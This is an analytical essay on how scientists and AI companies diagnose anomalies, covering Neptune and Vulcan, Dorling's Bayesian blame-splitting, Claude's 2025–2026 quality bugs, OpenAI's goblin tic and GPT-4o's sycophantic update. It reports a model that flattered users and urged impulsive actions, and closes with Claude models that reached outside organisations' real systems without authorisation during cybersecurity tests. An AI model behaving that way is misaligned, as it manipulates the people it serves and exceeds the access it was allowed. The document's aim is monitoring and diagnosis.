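Once astronomers knew that Uranus was a planet, they tried to calculate its orbit. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard could not find one that fitted both the recent observations and the older ones by astronomers who had mistaken it for a star. He blamed the older observations and left them out. Uranus soon strayed from the orbit he calculated from the rest. A few astronomers, including Britain's Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wondered whether the law of gravity held exactly at such distances. Others suspected that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams separately calculated where that planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

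Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 he calculated that the known planets left 38 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Later work raised the figure to 43. A heavier Venus could have explained this, but it would also have disturbed the earth's orbit more than astronomers observed. Le Verrier therefore proposed another planet, or a group of small bodies, closer to the sun. A country doctor reported seeing such a planet cross the sun, and astronomers called it Vulcan. Two other observers reported seeing something near the sun during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm it. Photographs of eclipses in the early 1900s showed no such planet. In November 1915 Albert Einstein found that his new theory of gravity,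 general relativity, explained the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

In 1859 astronomers had little reason to treat Mercury's anomaly differently from Uranus's. In each case, a planet strayed slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The theory had survived a much larger error in the moon's perigee, and an unseen planet, Neptune, had turned out to explain Uranus's orbit 13 years earlier. It was therefore sensible to guess first that another unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury.

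The two cases later diverged because astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan. Suppose an astronomer began 90% sure that Vulcan existed and thought each good search had an even chance of finding it. Five independent failures would cut that confidence to about 22%. But if Vulcan were too faint for the telescopes, the searches would all fail for the same reason, and five failures should lower the astronomer's confidence little more than one would.

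In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed that a dust cloud around the sun was pulling on Mercury, and many astronomers found this plausible. By then they could have known that Vulcan probably did not exist, but they had no strong reason to think that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing. Kuhn notes that the anomaly in Mercury's orbit played no part in causing the crisis that led to general relativity.

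### Dividing the blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem had identified the general problem, which is that a theory makes predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions. To predict Mercury's orbit, an astronomer needs Newton's law, a complete list of the bodies that pull on Mercury, and their masses. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Gelman and Shalizi note that separate evidence about one of them can often narrow the choice, as the earth's orbit did when Le Verrier considered a heavier Venus.

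Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, uses Bayes' rule to divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. His example is the moon, which appears to be speeding up very slowly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory fully explained this, and scientists celebrated the result. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the theory no longer matched the observations, but scientists saw this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary assumption that nothing was noticeably changing the speed of the earth's rotation. If friction from the tides makes the days longer, the moon seems to speed up.

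Dorling argues that the scientists were being rational, even though they seem to have counted the evidence only when it suited them. He guesses that a scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption a probability of 0.6, independently. If both were true, the observed result could not have happened. If the auxiliary assumption was false, some unknown influence was at work, and Dorling gives it a one in 20 chance of producing the right result, whether or not Newton was right. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, one of the rival theories had to explain the result. Dorling estimates that only 2% of the rivals, weighted by their plausibility, predicted an effect of this kind, and that each of those had a one in 20 chance of getting the size right. The probability of the result in this case is therefore 0.001.

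The last column of the table shows what would happen if the result had a probability of 0.5 under the rivals instead of 0.001.

| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Probability before | Probability of the result | Probability after | After, with 0.5 in place of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 54% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| True | False | 36% | 0.05 | 89.7% | 36% |
| False | True | 6% | 0.001 | 0.3% | 60% |
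| False | False | 4% | 0.05 | 10.0% | 4% |

With Dorling's numbers, the probability of Newton's theory hardly changes, from 90% to 89.7%, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%. With that one number changed, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 36% and that of the auxiliary assumption stays at 60%.

In his 1982 paper Dorling noticed that the one in 20 cancels out. If $T$ is the theory, $H$ the auxiliary assumption and $E$ the result, then

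$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\text{not }T\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}\times\frac{1}{1+r\,\dfrac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}}$$

where $r$ compares two ways of explaining the result. It is the probability of the result under the rival theories, with $H$ true, divided by its probability under an unknown influence. For the moon $r$ is 1/50, and in the changed example it is 10. With these starting probabilities, the theory falls below 50% once $r$ exceeds about 5.3, which happens when the rivals give the result a probability of more than 0.27.

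It matters less which of the two was initially more probable. If Newton's theory starts at 60% and the auxiliary assumption at 90%, the theory falls only to 56%, while the assumption falls to about 7%.

A wrong prediction can even count in a theory's favour. Dorling's example is an experiment to test whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. Physicists accepted the theory anyway, because the result would have been extremely improbable without such currents. Suppose they had put the odds against any unknown influence at 1,000 to 1, and the chance of the result if the theory was false at one in 10,000. If the theory and an unknown influence together made the result nearly certain, the experiment would raise the odds on the theory about tenfold. Flu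 Trends' estimates were similarly informative even when far too high, because their week-to-week changes still followed the flu.

Dorling thinks a theory is much more vulnerable to anomalies in the social sciences, where it is easy to find plausible rivals that predict the awkward result. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but nearly every rival theory was compatible with their rising. Deployed models usually have plausible rivals too. When Flu Trends overestimated flu, the idea that people had started searching differently was an obvious rival to the assumption of a constant relation between searches and illness. An error that nobody can explain should therefore often reduce confidence in a deployed model more than Mercury's orbit reduced confidence in Newton's theory.

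The method's obvious weakness is that whoever uses it has to supply the numbers, and could choose them to put the blame wherever they like. Dorling replies that his conclusion survives large changes in them. Even if the auxiliary assumption starts with a probability of 99%, it falls to about 17%, while Newton's theory falls only to 75%. But the conclusion depends on $r$, which is especially hard to estimate because the rivals include theories that nobody has thought of yet. Gelman and Shalizi object to a related proposal for choosing between paradigms by Bayes' rule, because a paradigm can end up with some probability only if scientists gave it some before they had heard of it.

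Mercury's orbit counted heavily against Newton's theory only once a rival could explain it, though the evidence barely changed. In 1859 no established rival predicted the extra 38 arcseconds per century in the orbit's precession. After 1915 general relativity predicted 43, which matched the best measurement available by then.

Even without exact numbers, the direction of an error can sometimes help to show what caused it. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse, to see whether its gravity bent their light as general relativity predicted. According to Dorling, the results from one of two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil supported Einstein's prediction, while those from the other, slightly larger telescope supported Newton's. The astronomers rejected the larger telescope's results, although they had no direct evidence at the time that it was faulty. They reasoned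 that heat could have distorted its mirror and shifted its results towards Newton's prediction, whereas it was hard to think of a fault that would have shifted the smaller telescope's results towards Einstein's. Likewise, in the music-streaming model, a failed join that fills listeners' activity with zeros could explain a fall in recorded activity, but not a rise.

### Whether a repair predicts anything new

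The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of repairs by what else they predict. Repairs are progressive if they predict things scientists didn't already know and at least some of those predictions come true. They are degenerating if they only explain away the anomalies that prompted them.

Neptune passes easily, because Le Verrier's repair told astronomers where to point a telescope. Vulcan also predicted something new, but the prediction failed.

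A third repair changed the law of gravity. Newton's force falls with the square of the distance. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would move as observed if the power were 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is $2+\delta$, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about $\pi\delta$ radians per revolution. With Hall's figure, the shift is 0.10 arcseconds per revolution. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

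Hall chose this number to fit the anomaly. But his law would also have to apply to the moon, which orbits the earth about 1,337 times per century, so the moon's perigee should move an extra 139 arcseconds per century. In 1903 Ernest Brown's more accurate calculation of the moon's motion ruled out this extra movement, and with it Hall's law. An arbitrary repair can therefore still be easy to test if it has consequences beyond the case it was designed for.

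Google's 2013 revision of Flu Trends was also testable. It should have made the next winter's estimates accurate, but most were still too high.

Lakatos's test works slowly. For years after 1859, Vulcan looked like a progressive repair that astronomers had yet to confirm. Lakatos also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating series of repairs, so his test, like Kuhn's list, provides no threshold. A team repairing a deployed model can set its own deadline by writing down, before the repair goes live, which errors should disappear and by when.

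### Anomalies that nobody noticed until later

Lightman and Gingerich (1992), in *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, argue that scientists sometimes recognize an anomaly only after a new theory explains it. They may have known the fact for centuries without seeing anything odd about it. Lightman and Gingerich call this "retrorecognition" and give five examples.

One concerns Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which are always closest to the earth when they are opposite the sun in the sky. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moved on a small circle that was carried around the earth. He had to choose the planet's speed so that it reached the near side of the small circle just when it was opposite the sun, and for 1,400 years nobody remarked on the coincidence. Copernicus's system needs no coincidence, because the earth is then passing between the sun and the planet. Even Copernicus did not mention the problem,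 and Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the next generation, was the first to point it out.

Another example is that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory this requires two kinds of mass to be equal, one that resists motion and one that responds to gravity. Newton tested this with pendulums and found no difference, and later physicists confirmed the equality to a few parts in a billion. They generally took it as given until Einstein built general relativity around it.

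Lightman and Gingerich suggest that such facts are hard to spot, that scientists tend to ignore problems they have no idea how to solve, and that science is conservative. Their claim is only about certain anomalies, and five examples chosen with hindsight cannot show how common the pattern is. The examples also leave out coincidences that really were coincidences. In one of the five cases, some people noticed early. Alexander von Humboldt suggested around 1800 that the lands on either side of the Atlantic had once been joined, but most geologists rejected the idea of moving continents until the 1960s, when they had a mechanism for it.

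The Epic Sepsis Model may be a recent example. Its reported accuracy looked like good performance until researchers suggested that the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Everyone had expected that accuracy, so an alarm for unexpected results would not have caught this.

A team can look for such cases by asking what a rival explanation would imply about records the team already has. If the sepsis model was copying clinicians, it should do much worse when researchers exclude scores produced after a clinician has acted. It did do much worse in the Michigan team's test, which also used a clinical definition of sepsis.

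### How far the comparison with science goes

Gelman and Shalizi see a resemblance between Kuhn's account and statistical practice. Analysts take a model's assumptions for granted when they update its estimates, as scientists do with a paradigm during normal science. When they check the model, they look for anomalies, and they replace it once the anomalies become intolerable. Kuhn's point that words change meaning between paradigms also has a small counterpart. If an analyst lets a regression line's slope vary between groups, the meaning of its intercept changes slightly.

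They warn against taking this too far. Kuhn would have regarded most model checking and most changes of model as puzzle-solving within one paradigm. A bank that replaces a normal distribution with a fat-tailed one still estimates tomorrow's losses from past returns, and its staff need no new training to understand the change. Kuhn also compared a change of paradigm to suddenly seeing a picture differently, whereas a bank can compare two risk models on the same data. A "paradigm failure" in a deployed model is therefore usually much smaller than anything Kuhn called a revolution.

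Gelman and Shalizi suggest that revolutions come in all sizes. A statistical consultant may rethink a problem several times in an afternoon, while a whole science may do so once in several decades. On that view, comparing a deployed model to Kuhn's paradigms is still useful, as long as nobody expects a failing forecast to behave like a failing theory of physics.

They do not discuss some further differences. Newton's law was as inaccurate in 1687 as in 1915, but by 1915 the measurements and the alternatives were better. A deployed model can be right for years and then become wrong because the world has changed. A long record of success is therefore a weaker defense of the model than it was of Newton's law.

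A deployed model also has a stated purpose, so people can decide in advance how much error is too much. The Basel Committee did this when it put banks with ten exceptions in 250 days in the red zone. Kuhn's scientists have no such rule because they haven't agreed on what a theory is for or how accurate it must be. But a threshold only determines when to act, not whether the model's assumptions are wrong, since a coding error can cause ten exceptions and a model with a false assumption can have none.

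The model also has an owner, who can replace it without waiting for a scientific community to agree. That makes change quicker, but the owner may lose money by admitting a fault. Any astronomer with a good telescope could look for Vulcan, but only Google had the data to test properly whether changes to its search page had spoiled Flu Trends.

Finally, people can often switch a deployed model off. Kuhn thought scientists who gave up a paradigm without another to replace it would be giving up science, since they would have no way to choose problems or interpret results. When staff at the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors kept diagnosing sepsis without them, so nobody had to find a better model first.

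Where there is no such fallback, Kuhn's description fits better. A bank must hold some amount of capital every day, so its supervisor can reject its risk model only by putting another rule in its place. Regulators have prepared for this by keeping a standard formula ready. A model owner who arranges a fallback before trouble starts can act on weaker evidence than one who has no other model to use.

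## Chatbot faults that passed for noise or for success

A company that runs a chatbot can usually restore an earlier version within a day or so, but first it has to notice that something is wrong. It rarely has a list of which answers were bad, so it relies on complaints, users' ratings and sets of test questions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both described faults that these sources were slow to reveal or made look like improvements.

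### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that had the same effect on Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, and two related products. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes.

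| Fault | Dates | Models | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some services | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely characters likely | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code |
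| A compiler bug could drop the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The same request worked once and failed the next time |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| After an hour's pause, Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
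| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Worse code |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August 2025 a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% for people who used Claude through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% for those who used it through Google. Some users therefore complained loudly while others, using what they thought was the same model, saw nothing wrong.

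In both years the complaints looked at first like normal variation. The 2026 faults affected different users on different schedules, so their combined effect resembled "broad, inconsistent degradation", as Anthropic put it. None of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April. Anyone who followed only total complaints might have decided that the problem was over, and a few days later that the repair had failed.

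### How a small share disappears in the average

Anthropic did not publish error rates for the misrouted requests, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose 10% of Claude's answers normally contain an error and the wrong servers double that to 20%. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the overall error rate is

$$0.992\times10\%+0.008\times20\%=10.08\%$$

which is a rise of 0.08 percentage points. To detect a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ by comparing two separate groups of requests, a team needs about

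$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

requests in each group. The 1.96 holds false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise.

| Share of requests on the wrong servers | Overall error rate | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (upper limit for Google's service) | 10.00004% | 9 trillion |
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's service) | 10.018% | 44 million |
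| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 from 5 August) | 10.08% | 2.2 million |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 11.6% | 5,900 |
| 100% (the affected stratum alone) | 20% | 200 |

At a share of 0.8%, about 25,000 requests would contain the 200 misrouted ones required in the last row. Looking at the stratum instead of the average therefore reduces the traffic needed by a factor of about 90. If the share halves, the number of requests needed quadruples for a team that looks only at the average and doubles for one that looks at the stratum.

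The team can find the right stratum without guessing it in advance. If it examines 1,000 strata and tightens its limits to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it needs about 600 requests from each. But it has to record the feature that matters, which here was the type of server that handled each request.

Complaint counts are diluted in the same way. Suppose people complain when a conversation of 50 messages contains ten or more errors. At the normal error rate, about 25 conversations in 1,000 reach that number by chance. If eight in 1,000 run entirely on the wrong servers, the expected number of complaints rises only to 29, of which 24 are unrelated to the fault. If 16% of conversations run on the wrong servers, the expected number rises to about 110. Treating whole conversations as affected is fairly realistic, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually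 went to the same server as the first.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. It had no good way of matching complaints to recent changes. The content of the complaints turned out to be more useful than their number. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, credits users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

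### Why the evaluations looked normal

Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 did not detect the faults users were reporting, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts a program as correct even if Claude broke it and then fixed it while the user waited. The share of correct final answers was therefore a poor test quantity for these faults. For the corrupted output, an excellent test quantity would have been the number of Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported, so they often couldn't inspect the bad cases.

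Expectation may have played a part too, as it did with Kuhn's trick playing cards. In April 2024 Anthropic's Jason Clinton answered earlier complaints about Claude by saying that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That may have been true at the time, but a frozen file guarantees the same answers only if everything that runs it also stays the same. By August 2025 Claude ran on three kinds of chip, and all three bugs were in the systems around the file.

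Even harmless changes to those systems alter individual answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model about 25,000 test questions, then repeated the run exactly. Rounding errors changed some answers, flipping the score between right and wrong on 1.3% of the questions. Changing the hardware or software raised that to 2.4–2.8%. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

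Flipped answers are therefore evidence of a fault only when they go disproportionately from right to wrong. Kübler and colleagues count the questions that went from right to wrong, $b$, and from wrong to right, $c$. If the new version is as good as the old one, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. With 100 flips, 65 or more would then go from right to wrong only about once in 570 trials. For a typical model that gets half the questions right and flips on 10% of them, this comparison has a fifth of the variance given by the formula for separate groups. On a larger model, it detected a statistically significant drop of 0.3 points.

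Pairing the questions does not remove the dilution. If 1.3% of answers flip anyway, detecting the 0.08-point rise from the routing error would take about 170,000 questions. The researchers therefore also recommend testing only the kind of task with the most significant drop. This works best when a fault affects one kind of task, while pooling all the questions is best for detecting a slight drop across all tasks. One compressed version of the small model lost only 0.11 points overall, with a p-value of 21%, but the worst-task test gave a p-value of 1.4%. That is suggestive at most, because they tried six compressed versions of that model, and the chance of at least one p-value that low among six sound versions is about 8%.

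Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't help if none of them come from the affected stratum. The reasoning bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an evaluation that works through its tasks without a break would never trigger it. Staff used Claude Code every day, but not the same builds as customers (InfoQ, 2026). When they tried the public version, an unrelated change to how Claude's reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

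In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers wrote a workaround for an occasional dropped word that also hid a compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The compiler bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running, so an engineer could make it disappear by looking for it.

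Outsiders who tried to measure the decline had too little data. One public tracker gave Claude Code 50 programming tasks once a day. If about half succeed, the daily success rate has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a lasting fall of 5 points would take three months on average to cross three-sigma limits. When the tracker was discussed on the forum Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench, a set of programming tests, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.3 points, and the same fall would probably show up on the first day. In the same discussion, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, reported a fault introduced on 26 January 2026 and removed two days later. The tracker would have tested only about 100 tasks in those two days.

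Users sometimes noticed a real fault but apparently misidentified its cause. One detailed analysis blamed a change that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen, but Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the change affected only the display. Users can easily mistake a rejection of their explanation for a rejection of their complaint, and Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

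### Faults that Anthropic could repair

The three bugs of 2025 were local faults. Anthropic corrected the routing, the setting and the code for choosing words, and did not have to retrain the model. The quickest way to find the routing error would have been to count ordinary requests on the servers for long inputs. Those servers were meant for a feature that Anthropic had yet to launch, so the count should have revealed the error on 5 August without anyone having to judge answers.

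The compiler bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest next words. A test comparing its results with those of the exact method could have exposed the bug before release, if it covered the few configurations in which the bug appeared. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code automatically, and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for this kind of bug, but unit tests don't catch everything. The reasoning bug of 2026 got past unit tests, end-to-end tests and several code reviews.

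That bug was also a local fault, and it had a side effect that a control chart could have caught. Claude Code stores recently processed text so that the next message costs less. The bug deleted old reasoning on every turn, which kept making the stored text useless. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of how often resumed sessions failed to find their stored text should have shown a jump soon after 26 March. It would have pointed engineers to the right part of the system, though it would not have shown that answers were getting worse.

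The cut in default reasoning was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had found that it lowered intelligence slightly and made waits much shorter, and the company wrongly judged that most users would prefer this. Changing one setting fixed the mistake, so it was hardly a paradigm failure, but no further testing of the model could have revealed it, because the error was about what users wanted. The quickest test would have been to release the change to a random half of users first and survey both halves.

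The instruction limiting the length of answers had passed several weeks of evaluations. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many tests can be luck. If there were 20 tests of 500 questions each, with 10% of answers flipping, the chance of at least one drop of three points or more would be about 29% even if the instruction did no harm. The same drop in two models makes luck less likely. Removing the instruction also had little downside, so Anthropic had good reason to do it without waiting for stronger evidence.

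### An update that users liked

Users' complaints about Claude were right, and the evaluations were falsely reassuring. In OpenAI's case, part of the reassurance came from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

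OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

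Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to go by the users' ratings despite the experts' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

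### Monitors that share the model's assumption

The A/B test looked like an independent check on the training, but both relied on the assumption that people approve of good answers. Let $\Delta q$ be the change in an update's real quality, $\Delta f$ the change in how much it flatters, and $w$ the approval that each unit of flattery earns. The change in approval is then roughly

$$\Delta a=\Delta q+w\,\Delta f$$

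Suppose quality falls by 1 unit and flattery rises by 4, with $w=0.5$. Approval then rises by 1. A test on a million users would measure that rise very precisely but still not reveal the fall in quality. Training that rewards approval can produce this combination by itself if flattery is easier to learn than quality.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh users' ratings against experts' unease. Suppose the chance that the update was sycophantic was 10% beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9, and that experts feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then triples those odds to 1 to 3. If users are as likely to approve of a sycophantic update as a sound one, their approval leaves the odds unchanged. If OpenAI had assumed that users were four times as likely to approve of a sound update, their approval would have cut the odds to 1 to 12, and releasing the model would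 have looked fairly safe.

These numbers are made up, and OpenAI has not said how often its experts feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they are uneasy about most of them, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. But delaying an update usually does little harm. At odds of 1 to 3, waiting is worthwhile if releasing a sycophantic model would do more than three times as much harm as holding back a sound one. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgments even when the A/B tests look good.

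Ordinary users could see the problem. Their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem, two days after the full release. The A/B test had involved far fewer people and, OpenAI says, lacked signals detailed enough to show sycophancy. Someone may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and still object, after reading several, that the model has become sycophantic. So the evidence counts against using approval of single answers to measure quality, but not against listening to users.

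The sycophancy was a paradigm failure in that both the training and the usual way of checking it relied on the false assumption that approval tracks quality. Restoring an old version took only a day, and there is a case for calling the fault a changed quantity, since the old mix of reward signals had kept sycophancy in check and OpenAI could in principle restore that balance. But OpenAI could not have used approval ratings to find the right balance, because giving approval more weight would have raised them.

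A control chart of approval would have shown an improvement. A team might still have investigated an unusually large rise, as it should a sudden fall in an error rate, but the chart would not have shown what to look for. A predictive check with a suitable test quantity would have been faster. OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions to judge the same plans and essays, presented once as a stranger's work and once as the user's own, and counted how often the verdict was kinder when the work was the user's. If that happened in 10% of cases with the old version and 20% with the new one, about 200 cases for each version would usually have been enough to detect the difference, by the same arithmetic as for the misrouted requests. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so proposing such a test would not have required hindsight.

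### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. It would have been much harder to propose a test for this habit. OpenAI noticed it in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

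The rise was almost certainly not noise. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of mentions, but even if there had been only 100 before the release and 275 after, the difference would be about nine standard deviations. It was less clear whether the rise mattered, since one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm. A company that investigated every word whose frequency had changed would never finish, because a new model differs from the old one in thousands of small ways.

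When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 the creatures were more common still, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. The rate of mentions in Nerdy responses was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx78$$

times the rate elsewhere.

An average can hide a concentration like that. Suppose goblins were at first equally rare under every personality, and Nerdy already produced 2.5% of responses in November. The overall rise of 175% could then have come entirely from a 71-fold rise within Nerdy. OpenAI does not report the split for November, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the concentration existed by then. If it did, counting goblins separately for each personality would have revealed it about four months earlier. This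 would have been the quickest of the methods to apply, since OpenAI already had the counts and knew which personality each user had chosen.

The concentration alone did not establish the cause. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, and the Nerdy instructions called for playful language. OpenAI therefore examined the training by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour. If creature words had no effect on the reward, the chance of 16 or more would be about 1.3%, and it would be smaller with more datasets at the same percentage. Because each comparison was between answers to the same task, Nerdy users' interest in fantasy games cannot explain the result.

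### Beyond the Nerdy setting

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. If they had gone from 100 to 400 per million answers with the personality, they might have gone from 2 to nearly 8 without it. The second increase, though nearly fourfold, would be easy to miss on a chart that showed both on a single scale.

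OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which reinforced the habit and could spread it beyond the Nerdy setting. A search of the training examples used for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

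The evidence for this spread is good but not conclusive. If the habit spread, we would expect it to rise in parallel with and without the personality, but a common cause, such as a change in the other training data, could also produce that pattern. Training a model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, would distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI does not report such an experiment and says only that the evidence taken together suggests a transfer from the Nerdy training.

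The reward's bias toward creatures was a local fault that OpenAI could remove. The assumption that training for one setting would affect only that setting also failed. Switching off a troublesome setting is an obvious repair, but it depends on the same assumption. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, mentions of goblins fell in one version of GPT-5.4. Yet GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This was a narrow paradigm failure because it discredited the practice of treating each personality as separate, not reinforcement learning as a whole.

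The most direct way to see the spread would have been to chart uses of "goblin" per million answers outside the Nerdy setting, on a proportional scale. OpenAI could have done this during training, before any user saw the model. Ordinary answers use the word so rarely that even a small leak from one setting to another would stand out, whereas a slight increase in playfulness would be almost impossible to measure.

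OpenAI has removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so its mentions of goblins don't show that these changes failed. In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid goblins to the model's instructions for Codex, a programming tool. If OpenAI's explanation is right, a model trained entirely after the changes should mention goblins about as rarely as the models before GPT-5.1 did, without being told to avoid them.

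## Four incidents first put down to operations and then to the model

OpenAI traced the goblins by examining how it had trained its models. Anthropic's first explanation of a more serious anomaly, in July 2026, relied heavily on what its models had written about their own actions. Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks.

In each of four incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

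Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three incidents, which the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). A model told it is offline might reasonably take whatever it finds for part of the exercise. On this view, the anomaly was a local fault, and the remedy was to fix the test environment. The auxiliary assumption that the test was sealed off had to be given up, but the assumption that the models would not do serious harm to finish a task could be kept.

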